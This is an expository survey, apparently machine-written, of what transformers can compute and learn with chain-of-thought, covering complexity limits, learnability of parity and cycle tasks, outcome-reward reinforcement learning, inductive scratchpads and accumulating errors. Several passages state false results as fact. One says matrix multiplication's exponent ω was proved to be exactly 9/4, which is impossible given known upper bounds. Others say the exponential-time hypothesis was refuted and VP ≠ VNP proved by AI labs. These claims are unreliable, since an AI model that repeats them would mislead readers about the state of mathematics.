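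A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading from left to right. Parity needs two states and the permutation task needs 120, so a transformer can solve both with a number of written steps proportional to the input length.

To simulate a Turing machine, the model must track what is on the tape. Each written token records what the machine did in one step, so to read a cell, the model must find the machine's last visit to it. Attention can add up the machine's movements only as an average, so cell 3 appears as 3/6 after six steps and as 3/12 after twelve. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with one over the number of steps, which gives (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12). These pairs point in the same direction because the first number in each is three times the second. Normalisation removes the difference in length, so the pairs match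 exactly and attention can find the right step.

A logarithmic number of steps adds little. Li and colleagues show that in their model, a transformer with log n steps still cannot solve problems outside TC0. For an input of 1,000 symbols, log n is about ten. If each written token is 0 or 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 different scratchpads. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This takes about one copy of the transformer's circuit per input symbol. With 1,000 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible scratchpads, far too many to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific reasoning problem for which log n steps would help.

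The table leaves open whether a smaller increase, say from n to n^1.01 steps, makes a difference. In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it does. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to r(n). For any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

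The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains every problem in the class on the left and at least one more. So no fixed polynomial number of steps is enough for all problems in P.

The proof begins with a much coarser result, that a transformer can solve problems with t⁹ written steps that it cannot solve with t. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer's t written steps in at most t³ time, and by a classic theorem it can solve more problems in t⁹ time than in t³. A transformer can solve those additional problems with t⁹ written steps, because that is enough to simulate a Turing machine for t⁹ time.

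Le and colleagues then narrow the gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols. They assume, for contradiction, that n² steps are no better than n. If a transformer can solve a problem in n³ steps, they add stars to each input until its length is about N = n^1.5. Since n³ is about N², the assumption implies that N steps are enough for the padded problem. A model given the original input can write the stars itself and then solve the padded problem, in about n^1.5 steps total. So n³ steps would be no better than n². Repeating the argument shows that n⁴ would be no better than n³, and eventually that n⁹ would be no better than n, which contradicts the coarse result.

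The difficult part is building this into a transformer, because the stars would normally affect the attention averages. The argument also doesn't work for fewer than n steps. It proves that some problems require the extra steps, but it doesn't identify one that people would want to solve.

### How many steps do particular tasks need?

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* derives lower bounds on the number of steps that specific tasks require in a simplified model, where each attention head retrieves information from exactly one position. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), parity, multiplication and finding the median all require a number of steps at least proportional to n. Determining whether one point leads to another in a directed graph without cycles takes at least on the order of |E| log |V| steps, where |E| is the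 number of connections and |V| the number of points. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of these bounds, so the scratchpads can't be made much shorter in this model.

The lower bound for parity applies to heads that attend to one position at a time, which can't count. Ordinary attention can count because it averages over many positions, so the bound does not carry over to it and is consistent with parity being in TC0. But trained transformers usually do need written steps for parity on long inputs, so the bound is closer to what happens in practice.

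Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison with Turing machines also gives a lower bound on the steps needed for context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as brackets in a program. A number of steps proportional to n can be enough for all of these languages only if a computer can recognise each one in roughly n² time. The best method they cite takes about n^ω time, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4. At that value, the method takes about n^2.25 time, which is still more than n².

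### What the theorems depend on

The positive results, such as the simulation of circuits, don't depend on unproved conjectures. Neither do the hierarchy theorem and the result that a transformer with fixed depth and precision can't compute parity for inputs of every length. But the claim that a transformer can't compose permutations without written steps assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, and the claim about reachability in graphs depends on a similar assumption.

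There is little hope of avoiding the assumption for permutations. If the vectors may grow with the input, transformers with log n bits compute exactly the problems in TC0, so a proof that they cannot compose permutations of five objects would also prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described proving such limits on TC0 as a central open problem. AI systems have since settled several famous questions in complexity theory, but this one is not among the results that Aaronson lists. One of the new results is Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

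Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it seemed a year ago. The exponential-time hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had based many results on it since 1999. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The theorems about transformers do not use this hypothesis, but they rely on others that theorists believe for similar reasons.

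The models in the theorems are also idealised. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use saturated attention, in which a head divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the rest no weight, whereas ordinary attention gives every position at least a little. The constructions also change the normalisation slightly and prevent a position from attending to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs of what a transformer can compute rely on these changes, but their upper limits on what it can compute do not.

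Written steps may not help a transformer that has no position encodings. Ahvonen and colleagues studied encoder–decoder transformers, which process the input and the output in separate stacks of layers, with ordinary attention and fixed-precision numbers but no position encodings. Even when such a model writes tokens before its answer, it can use only how often each symbol occurs in the input, counted up to some maximum. It can recognise strings with exactly five a's, but not strings with more a's than b's. It also can't solve parity or permutation problems. To use a running result, the model must find the next symbol to process, and it can't do that without position encodings.

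The theorems also don't show whether training finds the right weights. In the circuit simulation, the researchers choose the weights and position encodings by hand. Proving that training works requires a separate analysis of how the weights change. The permutation experiments show that training can succeed when the data includes the correct steps, but they cover only small models on artificial tasks. The failures without steps also don't prove that no solution exists at the tested lengths.

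### Using more layers instead of more tokens

Besides writing steps, a transformer can get more serial computation from extra layers or from running the same layers repeatedly, a design called a looped transformer. According to *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), T loops can do everything that T written steps can.

Loops can also be much faster than written steps. About log n loops are enough to determine whether two points in a graph are connected, while a transformer with log n written steps stays inside TC0. The first loop can find which points are at most two connections apart, and each later loop can double that distance, so ten loops cover paths of about a thousand connections. Log n written steps add only log n tokens, few enough for a circuit to check every possible scratchpad. A circuit can't do the same for loops, because each one updates the vectors at all positions.

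A similar shortcut works for permutations. A looped model can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, as in the knockout layout for parity, and reduce 1,000 instructions to one in ten rounds. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) gives a construction for such problems with close to the smallest possible depth and far fewer parameters than a model with separate layers. Looping is faster than a scratchpad but doesn't necessarily take less computation. Ten rounds over 1,000 positions take 10,000 updates, while a scratchpad for the same list takes 1,000 steps.

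The shortcut works only when a problem has a fast parallel solution. Most theorists believe some problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, have no such solution. For those problems, a looped model may need about as many rounds as a scratchpad has steps. A looped model also keeps its intermediate results in vectors that people can't easily read.

Combining a million permutations in pairs takes only 20 rounds. If each round needs two layers, 40 layers are enough, and many current language models have more than that. Such models may have enough depth to handle the lists people give them without written steps, and their failures may have more to do with the limits of training than with depth.

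## Why are some tasks learnable only when the steps are taught?

Training from scratch starts with random weights and improves them by gradient descent. Each iteration calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works well when a partly correct model has a lower error than a completely wrong one, because small improvements can then build on each other. On some tasks, partial progress doesn't reduce the error at all, so a model can have enough layers to solve the task and still never begin to learn it.

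The standard example is a version of parity in which only k of the n bits count and the model is not told which. Suppose the first three of six bits count. A model that uses two of them does no better than one that uses none, because the third bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The model can predict the answer only by combining all three.

With 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose the 32 that count. Kim and Suzuki explain that the gradient is almost the same whichever choice is correct, because any two choices give the same answer on exactly half of all strings. Averaged over all strings, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct choice is about a billion times smaller than the gradient could be, so small numerical errors can obscure it.

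The examples contain enough information to identify the right bits. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, can do so from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the string. But it combines examples with one another, whereas the training that Kim and Suzuki analyse computes a correction for each example separately and averages the corrections.

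### The globality degree

Abbe and colleagues proposed a general measure for identifying such tasks, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens a model must consider together to learn anything useful about the answer. They assume the model also knows how often each token occurs, because a transformer can easily get these counts by averaging over all positions.

In the formal definition, X is an input of n tokens, Y is the answer, and P̂ is the list of token counts. X[S] stands for the tokens at a set of positions S. The globality degree is the size of the smallest set S for which

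I(X[S], P̂; Y) = n^(−O(1)).

I is mutual information, which measures how much the tokens and counts reduce uncertainty about the answer. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The right-hand side means the information may shrink as inputs get longer, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n². A model that uses this information can do slightly better than guessing, which theorists call weak learning.

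The parity of k bits in an n-bit input has globality degree k when k is at most half of n, because any k − 1 of those bits give no information about the answer. If all n bits count, the number of 1s determines the answer. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some transformers can learn full parity if they start out mostly ignoring token positions.

With a scratchpad, the model makes several smaller predictions, and the globality degree is the largest number of tokens that any one prediction needs from the input or earlier steps. Each running result needs only two tokens, so the degree falls from k to 2, however large k is. Small transformers with this scratchpad learned to find the parity of the first 200 bits in 400-bit strings. Training time varied between random starts, but every run succeeded.

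Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that combines bits in pairs, as in the knockout layout. At each step, the model has to find the two earlier results whose parity it should compute. Kim and Suzuki write bits as +1 and −1, so the parity of two bits is their product. Multiplying the correct label for a step by the two right inputs gives +1 in every example. Over 100,000 examples, these products add up to 100,000. For a wrong pair, +1 and −1 are equally common, so the sum is typically a few hundred. The right pair therefore stands out in the gradient from the start, and with teacher forcing, a single update is enough to learn every step. The result depends on a simplified design in which the feed-forward layer already computes the parity of two bits and training only adjusts the attention.

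Kim and Suzuki also tested less carefully tuned training on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits. Teacher forcing made the task learnable, although it can leave a model badly prepared for its own mistakes. Another model received the correct label for every step but had to continue from its own earlier results during training. It got better at the steps but never at the final answer, because errors in the first levels carried through to all the later ones. This model succeeded once the researchers added a filter that blocked later levels until the earlier ones produced useful results.

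### Finding a path around a cycle

Many reasoning problems involve following a chain of links. If task 4 comes before task 1 and task 1 comes before task 5, then task 4 comes before task 5. Abbe and colleagues represent such problems as graphs in which arrows connect nodes, and ask whether the arrows lead from one node to another.

The first experiment used random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 arrows. A transformer reached about 80% accuracy with direct prediction, but it relied on a shortcut. A rule that answers "not connected" only when no arrow leaves the first node or none enters the second gets about 82% right, and the model answered "not connected" almost only in such cases. On graphs without this clue, its accuracy fell to 50%, even when the two nodes were only two arrows apart.

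In the cycle task, arrows connect 2n nodes in either one large cycle or two separate cycles of n nodes each. The question is whether two given nodes are in the same cycle. If they are, they are n steps apart. Every node has exactly one arrow entering and one leaving, so its immediate surroundings give no clue to the answer. Any n − 1 arrows look the same in both cases, because they are too few to close even the smaller cycle. The globality degree is therefore at least n.

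Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, using 512 new graphs at each iteration. The number of iterations needed for 95% accuracy rose steeply with n for all three models. For n = 7 and above, the smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations, or more than 50 million graphs. A graph with n = 7 has only 14 arrows, which a person could trace in a few seconds.

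With a scratchpad, the model writes down the path. For example, the arrows might be a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t and x→q, and the question might be whether a leads to t. The model writes a, x, q, a and then 0 for "not connected", because the path has returned to a without reaching t.

This lowers the globality degree to 3, because the current node and the two ends of one arrow together give some information about the next node. If the arrow starts at the current node, it ends at the next one. An arrow at a fixed place in the list starts at the current node with a probability of only 1 in 2n, but this probability shrinks slowly enough to satisfy the definition. With the path written out, the transformer learned the task easily as n grew. It still failed on paths longer than those in training, a separate problem covered in the next section.

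### What the theorem proves

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. They have not proved either direction in general. Their theorem shows that a transformer can't efficiently learn to do better than guessing on one variant of the cycle task, whose globality degree grows with input length.

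In this variant, the arrows form either one cycle of 3n nodes or three cycles of n nodes each. They can be pictured as three strands that run side by side through n stages. At each stage the strands may change places, and after the last stage their ends join the starts. If every strand ends in its original place, there are three cycles. The input lists the stages in order, each as a permutation of three objects.

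The proof swaps neighbouring stages in the list, which usually changes the result. The transformer starts with random weights and random position encodings, so it has no built-in preference for any order. If it could learn the original task, it could learn the swapped versions equally well. But there are exponentially many swapped versions, and their answers are almost unrelated, so no single function can match more than a few. The average gradient therefore contains almost no information about the correct version, and training ends with nearly the same weights as it would with random labels.

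This is a limit on learnability, not expressivity. Composing permutations of three objects is in TC0, and the theorem also covers transformers of any polynomial size, which can have many more layers. Unlike the claim that a transformer can't directly compose permutations of five objects, this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

The proof assumes that attention works in both directions, that the updates use an average over all possible inputs or a very large batch, and that the size of the model and the number of updates grow only polynomially. The models in the experiments instead used attention only to earlier tokens and learned position encodings. The theorem is also about long inputs. Its bound on how much difference the true labels can make is a polynomial times 2^(−n/12). At n = 7, the exponential factor is still about 0.67, so the theorem doesn't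 explain why the 10-million-parameter model failed there. The experiments suggest that the difficulty starts at much smaller sizes and also affects more common designs.

### Room to write is not enough

Both scratchpads in these experiments came with the correct steps. Abbe and colleagues call this an educated scratchpad. In practice, the correct steps are often unavailable. If a program can generate them easily, there may be little need for a transformer to do so, and if they are hard to generate, nobody can produce them for a large training set. With the alternative, an agnostic scratchpad, the model can write anything before answering, and training scores each entry only by whether the final answer is correct.

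Abbe and colleagues prove that a transformer that isn't taught what to write in its scratchpad does not do noticeably better than guessing on the three-cycle task, even with a scratchpad of any polynomial length. The proof is almost the same as before. At the start of training, the model's entries have no useful relation to the answer, and changing one of them makes a correct answer neither more nor less likely. They conjecture that the same is true of every task whose globality degree grows with the input.

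One of Kim and Suzuki's experiments also supports this. Their "direct" model ran 31 times on its own output, so it could build up intermediate results as the successful models did, but it was trained only on the final answer. It stopped improving almost immediately and did no better than chance. Using several layers instead of repeated runs didn't help either.

### When does a reward for the answer teach the steps?

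The success of reasoning models seems to contradict the idea that some tasks are learnable only when the steps are taught, because their reinforcement learning relies largely on rewards for correct final answers. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in some settings, learning from final outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from feedback on every step. The frequent success of outcome rewards therefore needs an explanation.

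Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a condition that applies to each step. They imagine a model that already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use when. Let A be the event that it chooses a particular skill at a particular step. The task-advantage ratio is

P(correct final answer | A) / P(correct final answer | not A).

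Training makes that choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. When the right choices have a clear advantage, the number of training iterations needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long or settle on the wrong steps.

Suppose, for example, that a model computing parity has just written one running result and must still write several more, each equally likely to be correct. An even number of mistakes cancels out, so a wrong step can still lead to the right answer.

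| Accuracy of each later step | Steps left | Right answer after a correct step | Right answer after a wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 75.6% | 24.4% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 30 | 50.06% | 49.94% | 1.002 |
| 99% | 30 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 3.4 |

A model that guesses the later steps, as one with an agnostic scratchpad does at the start of training, learns nothing from the reward. A model with 90% accuracy gets a clear signal on short problems and almost none on long ones. With 99% accuracy, it can also learn from the long ones. So a reward for the answer can teach the steps if the model is already fairly good at them, or if the training data includes problems short enough for an imperfect model to learn from.

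### What pretraining contributes

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the first of these conditions. The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples included the running results, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than 10 million examples, the models did no better than chance when they always chose the most likely next token. Because all 50 bits count, the number of 1s determines the answer, but the models did not find that solution.

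The models had learned the scratchpad but rarely used it. Of every 100 training examples, 25 include the steps, so they begin with the first running result and continue. About 37 of the other 75 consist of a single answer that happens to be the same symbol. After writing that symbol, the model is therefore more likely to stop than to continue. Stopping and continuing become equally likely when a third of the examples include the steps, which is the threshold Tsilivis and colleagues found in experiments with 25 bits.

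Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy to 100% within a small number of examples. Solutions with running results were almost always correct, while direct answers were correct half the time. So if training keeps only the correct attempts, the odds of writing the steps double each round. If 25% of attempts include the steps at first, 40% do after one round, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, passing the threshold takes six rounds.

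Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simpler, linear model that this two-stage training learns parity in polynomial time, unless worked examples are exponentially rare. The theorem uses a reward that checks the whole scratchpad, but the experiments also succeeded with a reward based only on the answer. In both cases, the model had already learned the running results from the earlier training data, so it did not have to discover them during reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers and included the steps in only 10% of the examples, none of three runs learned the steps in the first stage, so there were no learned steps for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

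Other theoretical work finds the same requirement. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that efficient learning is impossible in general unless the starting model already gives good responses with reasonable probability. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) analyses the method of sampling many solutions and training on those with correct final answers. It finds that the number of samples needed per question is inversely proportional to the starting model's probability of producing a correct chain.

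### Why easier examples help

Correct chains quickly become rare as problems get longer. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of parity with an unknown set of bits. A model with 20 equally likely choices at each of five steps gets all five right about once in 3.2 million attempts. If it can learn the steps one at a time, in order, it needs around 20 attempts for each, or 100 in total. Bu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, training on gradually longer problems needs a polynomial number of samples, while starting with the longest ones needs exponentially many.

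*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar contrast on a task much like the cycle task. The input describes two separate chains of n nodes, and the model has to find the end of the chain containing a given node. It writes one node after another until it reaches either end, and receives a reward only if that end is the right one. The paper studies a one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for following the arrows forwards rather than backwards.

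At first, the model often jumps to an unrelated node. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward no longer depends on what it did before. If each step has a 10% chance of a jump, the model has a 73% chance of avoiding one on a three-step path, but only about a 0.5% chance on a 50-step path. The reward therefore favors forward steps much more clearly on short paths than on long ones.

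The transformer learns in polynomial time to move forward reliably if a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, and it then also does so from starting points it has never seen. If every problem requires a number of steps proportional to n, its behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in n, so a weak preference from pretraining is not enough by itself. The theorem assumes this preference, but in experiments with easy examples, one-layer transformers also learned the task from small random weights.

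Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. Reinforcement learning on only problems of difficulty 15 led to 52.9% accuracy at that difficulty. Training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised accuracy to 96.2%. Accuracy was still 91.6% when the mixture stopped at 10, so training on easier problems helped more than training only on problems as hard as those in the test. Easy problems also helped in a comparison that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. Training on only very easy problems did not work.

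The gaps between difficulty levels in the training data also matter. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) study a transformer that can already carry out one step of a task like rearranging objects, but has to learn which instruction comes next. Rewards for final answers are enough for it to learn short sequences. Beyond a critical length, the gradient from these rewards is exponentially small at the start of training, although step supervision still works. If the training set mixes lengths that increase gradually, success at each length makes the next one learnable, even if the problems aren't presented in order. Large gaps between lengths cause long periods without progress, followed by sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

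Easy examples can help even without a scratchpad. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to answer the cycle task directly on a mixture of sizes from n = 2 to n = 7. It began to do better than chance at n = 7 within 30,000 iterations, whereas a model trained only on that size had made no progress in 100,000. Their theory allows for this, because the globality degree depends on the whole set of training problems, and the small cycles lower it. Writing out the path was still much more efficient.

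For parity, a series of shorter, easier problems supplies much the same information as a scratchpad. The answer for the first bit is the first running result, the answer for the first two bits is the second, and so on. A model trained on all these problems receives every running result as a final answer, though never all in one list. The theorem on agnostic scratchpads excludes this kind of training because it assumes that all training problems have the same length.

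Another way to shorten a hard problem is to give the model part of the solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of L parities, each depending on the one before. A model that guesses all of them is right with probability 2^(−L). If it is given every step except the last, its chance is about one half, which is enough to learn that step. Training then removes the given steps little by little. With some amounts of data, this method learns the task when ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning does not. It does require the correct steps to be available for use as hints.

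Training on easier problems first does not always make written steps unnecessary. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained models to find the parity of a randomly chosen subset of bits in a 20-bit string. Training had 20 phases, each adding one more variable bit. A model that was allowed more intermediate tokens as the problem grew stayed close to perfect throughout. A model that went through the same phases without intermediate tokens got steadily worse as the number of variable bits grew.

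## Does a scratchpad still work on problems longer than those it was trained on?

A model that has learned a procedure correctly should be able to repeat it as many times as a problem requires. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the cycle task, in which a model follows arrows from one node and writes down the path until it reaches a second node or returns to the start. Every graph had 24 nodes and 24 arrows, so the training and test questions were the same length. The path always took 6 steps in training, ending either at the second node or back at the start of a 6-node cycle, but it took 12 steps in the test.

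The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on 6-step paths but failed on 12-step paths. The correct rule is to stop when the path reaches one of the two nodes, but a wrong rule such as "give the answer after the sixth node" fits all the training examples equally well. An ordinary scratchpad also makes the wrong rule easy to learn, because the model can use the positions of its earlier entries to count its steps.

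### Hiding all but the last state

Abbe and colleagues' solution, the inductive scratchpad, hides this information. It suits tasks in which the same operation, g, computes each new state from the question Q and the last state:

s[1] = g(Q), s[2] = g(Q, s[1]), …, s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1]).

One special token separates the question from the scratchpad, and another marks the end of each state. While the model writes a new state, a mask blocks attention to all earlier states except the previous one. The software also renumbers the positions as if the previous state came straight after the question. If the question takes up 100 tokens, the previous state starts at position 101 on both the third step and the thirtieth. The input has the same layout at every step, so the model can't learn a rule that depends on the number of steps.

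A simple way to train such a model is to cut each scratchpad into separate examples, in which the model sees the question and one state and predicts the next state. Abbe and colleagues instead trained on whole scratchpads with two copies of each state, one as the output of a step and the other as the input to the next. The mask keeps the steps apart, and the input copies don't count towards the error. When in use, language models normally store the vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. But the stored vectors for a state contain information from the state before it, so the software has to recompute them when the model moves on to the next step.

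In the cycle task, each state is just the current node. With an inductive scratchpad, a model trained on 6-step paths could also follow 12-step paths.

Many language models encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, but this doesn't have the same effect. The question gets further away with each new state, so later steps still look different from earlier ones, and the model can still attend to all the old states.

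### Longer parities and sums

An inductive scratchpad works only if each state contains everything that the next step needs. For parity, the running result is not enough, because a model that sees only the latest 0 or 1 can't determine how many bits it has processed. Abbe and colleagues therefore included the position of the current bit in each state. They also put random gaps between the bits. For example, the string 1 0 1 1 might become _ 1 0 _ _ 1 _ 1, with positions numbered from 0.

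| State | Position | Bit | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The model learns a separate vector for each position, so training on strings of up to 30 bits without gaps would leave the vectors for later positions untrained. Abbe and colleagues spread the bits of every string over 60 positions, leaving gaps, so that even short strings trained all the vectors. After training on up to 30 bits, the model did well on 50 bits, and some runs also did well on 55 bits, depending on the random starting weights. The longer strings needed more steps but used only positions the model had seen in training.

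The same method worked for addition. Each state recorded the positions of the two digits being added, the carry and the sum so far. Models trained on numbers with up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers, and some runs reached 20 digits.

A different layout removes the need to search for the right digits. It puts random letters and a marker (shown as a slash in the table) in front of each number, then rotates both numbers by one place at every step.

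| The two numbers | Sum so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| f s / 2 9 + i h / 5 7 | | 0 |
| 9 f s / 2 + 7 i h / 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 9 f s / + 5 7 i h / | 8 6 | 0 |

The next digits to add are always at the right-hand end, and the calculation is finished when the marker reaches that end. Each state includes both numbers, so the model doesn't need to see the original question again. Models trained on numbers with up to 4 digits could add numbers with 26 digits, and a few runs reached 30. However, the input is unnatural, because someone has to add the letters and markers before the model can start.

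Earlier work had shown that format makes a large difference. Abbe and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues, in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), found it helpful to write the sum in reverse order, because carries move from right to left. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. A model that starts with the leftmost digit has to work out all the carries first, while one that starts on the right needs only two digits and one carry at a time. Reversal and scratchpads made addition easier to learn, but Lee and colleagues' small models still did not generalise to longer numbers.

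Abbe and colleagues also collected results from other methods.

| Task | Method | Longest in training | Longest solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No position encodings | 8 | 12 |
| Parity | Pretrained model with 128 billion parameters, fine-tuning, prompting and a scratchpad | 8 | 20 |
| Parity | Scratchpad and a label before each bit | 30 | 50 |
| Parity | Inductive scratchpad with gaps | 30 | 55 |
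| Addition | No position encodings | 8 | 9 |
| Addition | Scratchpad with a recursive format | 10 | 12 |
| Addition | Encoder-only model with relative positions | 5 | 15 |
| Addition | Reversed sum and a label before each digit | 40 | 50 |
| Addition | The same, plus relative and randomised positions | 40 | 65 |
| Addition | Inductive scratchpad with gaps | 10 | 18 |
| Addition | Inductive scratchpad with rotation | 4 | 26 |

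The second parity result comes from Anil and colleagues' *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). The table doesn't show which method is best, because the experiments used different test data and gave the models different kinds of help. Labels, for instance, turn a sum into something like a5b4 + a3b7, which tells the model which digits belong together. The models also differ in size, and Abbe and colleagues used only about 10 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the largest model in the table. The ranking also depends on the measure. Going from 4 digits to 26 is a much larger relative increase than going from 40 to 65, but the second method adds more digits and can handle longer numbers.

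### How quickly small errors add up

Outsiders usually don't know how long the problems in a large commercial language model's training data were, so researchers instead measure how many steps the model can carry out before it makes a mistake. If each step is correct with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | All of 100 steps correct | All of 1,000 steps correct | Steps until success falls to 50% |
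|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, notes that similar arguments have served as evidence for a fundamental limit on language models, and cites *Faith and Fate* (2023) by Dziri and colleagues as an example. But the formula also gives a reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

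H ≈ ln s / ln p.

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles H. Raising p from 99.9% to 99.95% would hardly be noticeable on a test with single-step questions, but it would let a model complete tasks about twice as long.

Real errors don't have to follow this formula. A model can notice a mistake and correct it, in which case long tasks go better than the formula predicts. Mistakes can also make later ones more likely, or occur repeatedly at the same difficult step. Cai and colleagues describe the effect of an early error as

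eₜ₊₁ = Jₜeₜ + εₜ,

where eₜ is the error after step t, Jₜ determines how much of it carries over, and εₜ is the new error. If each step shrinks the existing error, an early slip fades away, but if the steps enlarge it, the slip can ruin the result. They intend this as an analogy, since the state of an argument is not normally a number.

### Running totals over many turns

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in a task that requires almost no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to give each new total without any reasoning in between.

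Sinha and colleagues found that all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, except the two smallest, were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. The model's accuracy must therefore have fallen along the way, and the researchers found this decline when they scored each update separately, whether or not the previous total was right.

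The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the models' reaction to their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on them. They became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain more of them.

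Larger models also showed this effect, and asking models to check their answers did not fully remove it. Deleting the earlier turns helped, which fits the idea behind the inductive scratchpad. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected even when the whole history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern. Their software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers.

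Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters managed at most six words. The table shows the results for four reasoning models from 2025. The last column is calculated from the formula above, assuming independent errors.

| Model | Longest list | Steps per error |
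|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

A list of numbers can be added in any order or in groups, so the task is not inherently serial, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5's score therefore shows that it can do a lot of accurate work in one response, but not necessarily that it can do 2,176 operations that each depend on the one before.

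### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

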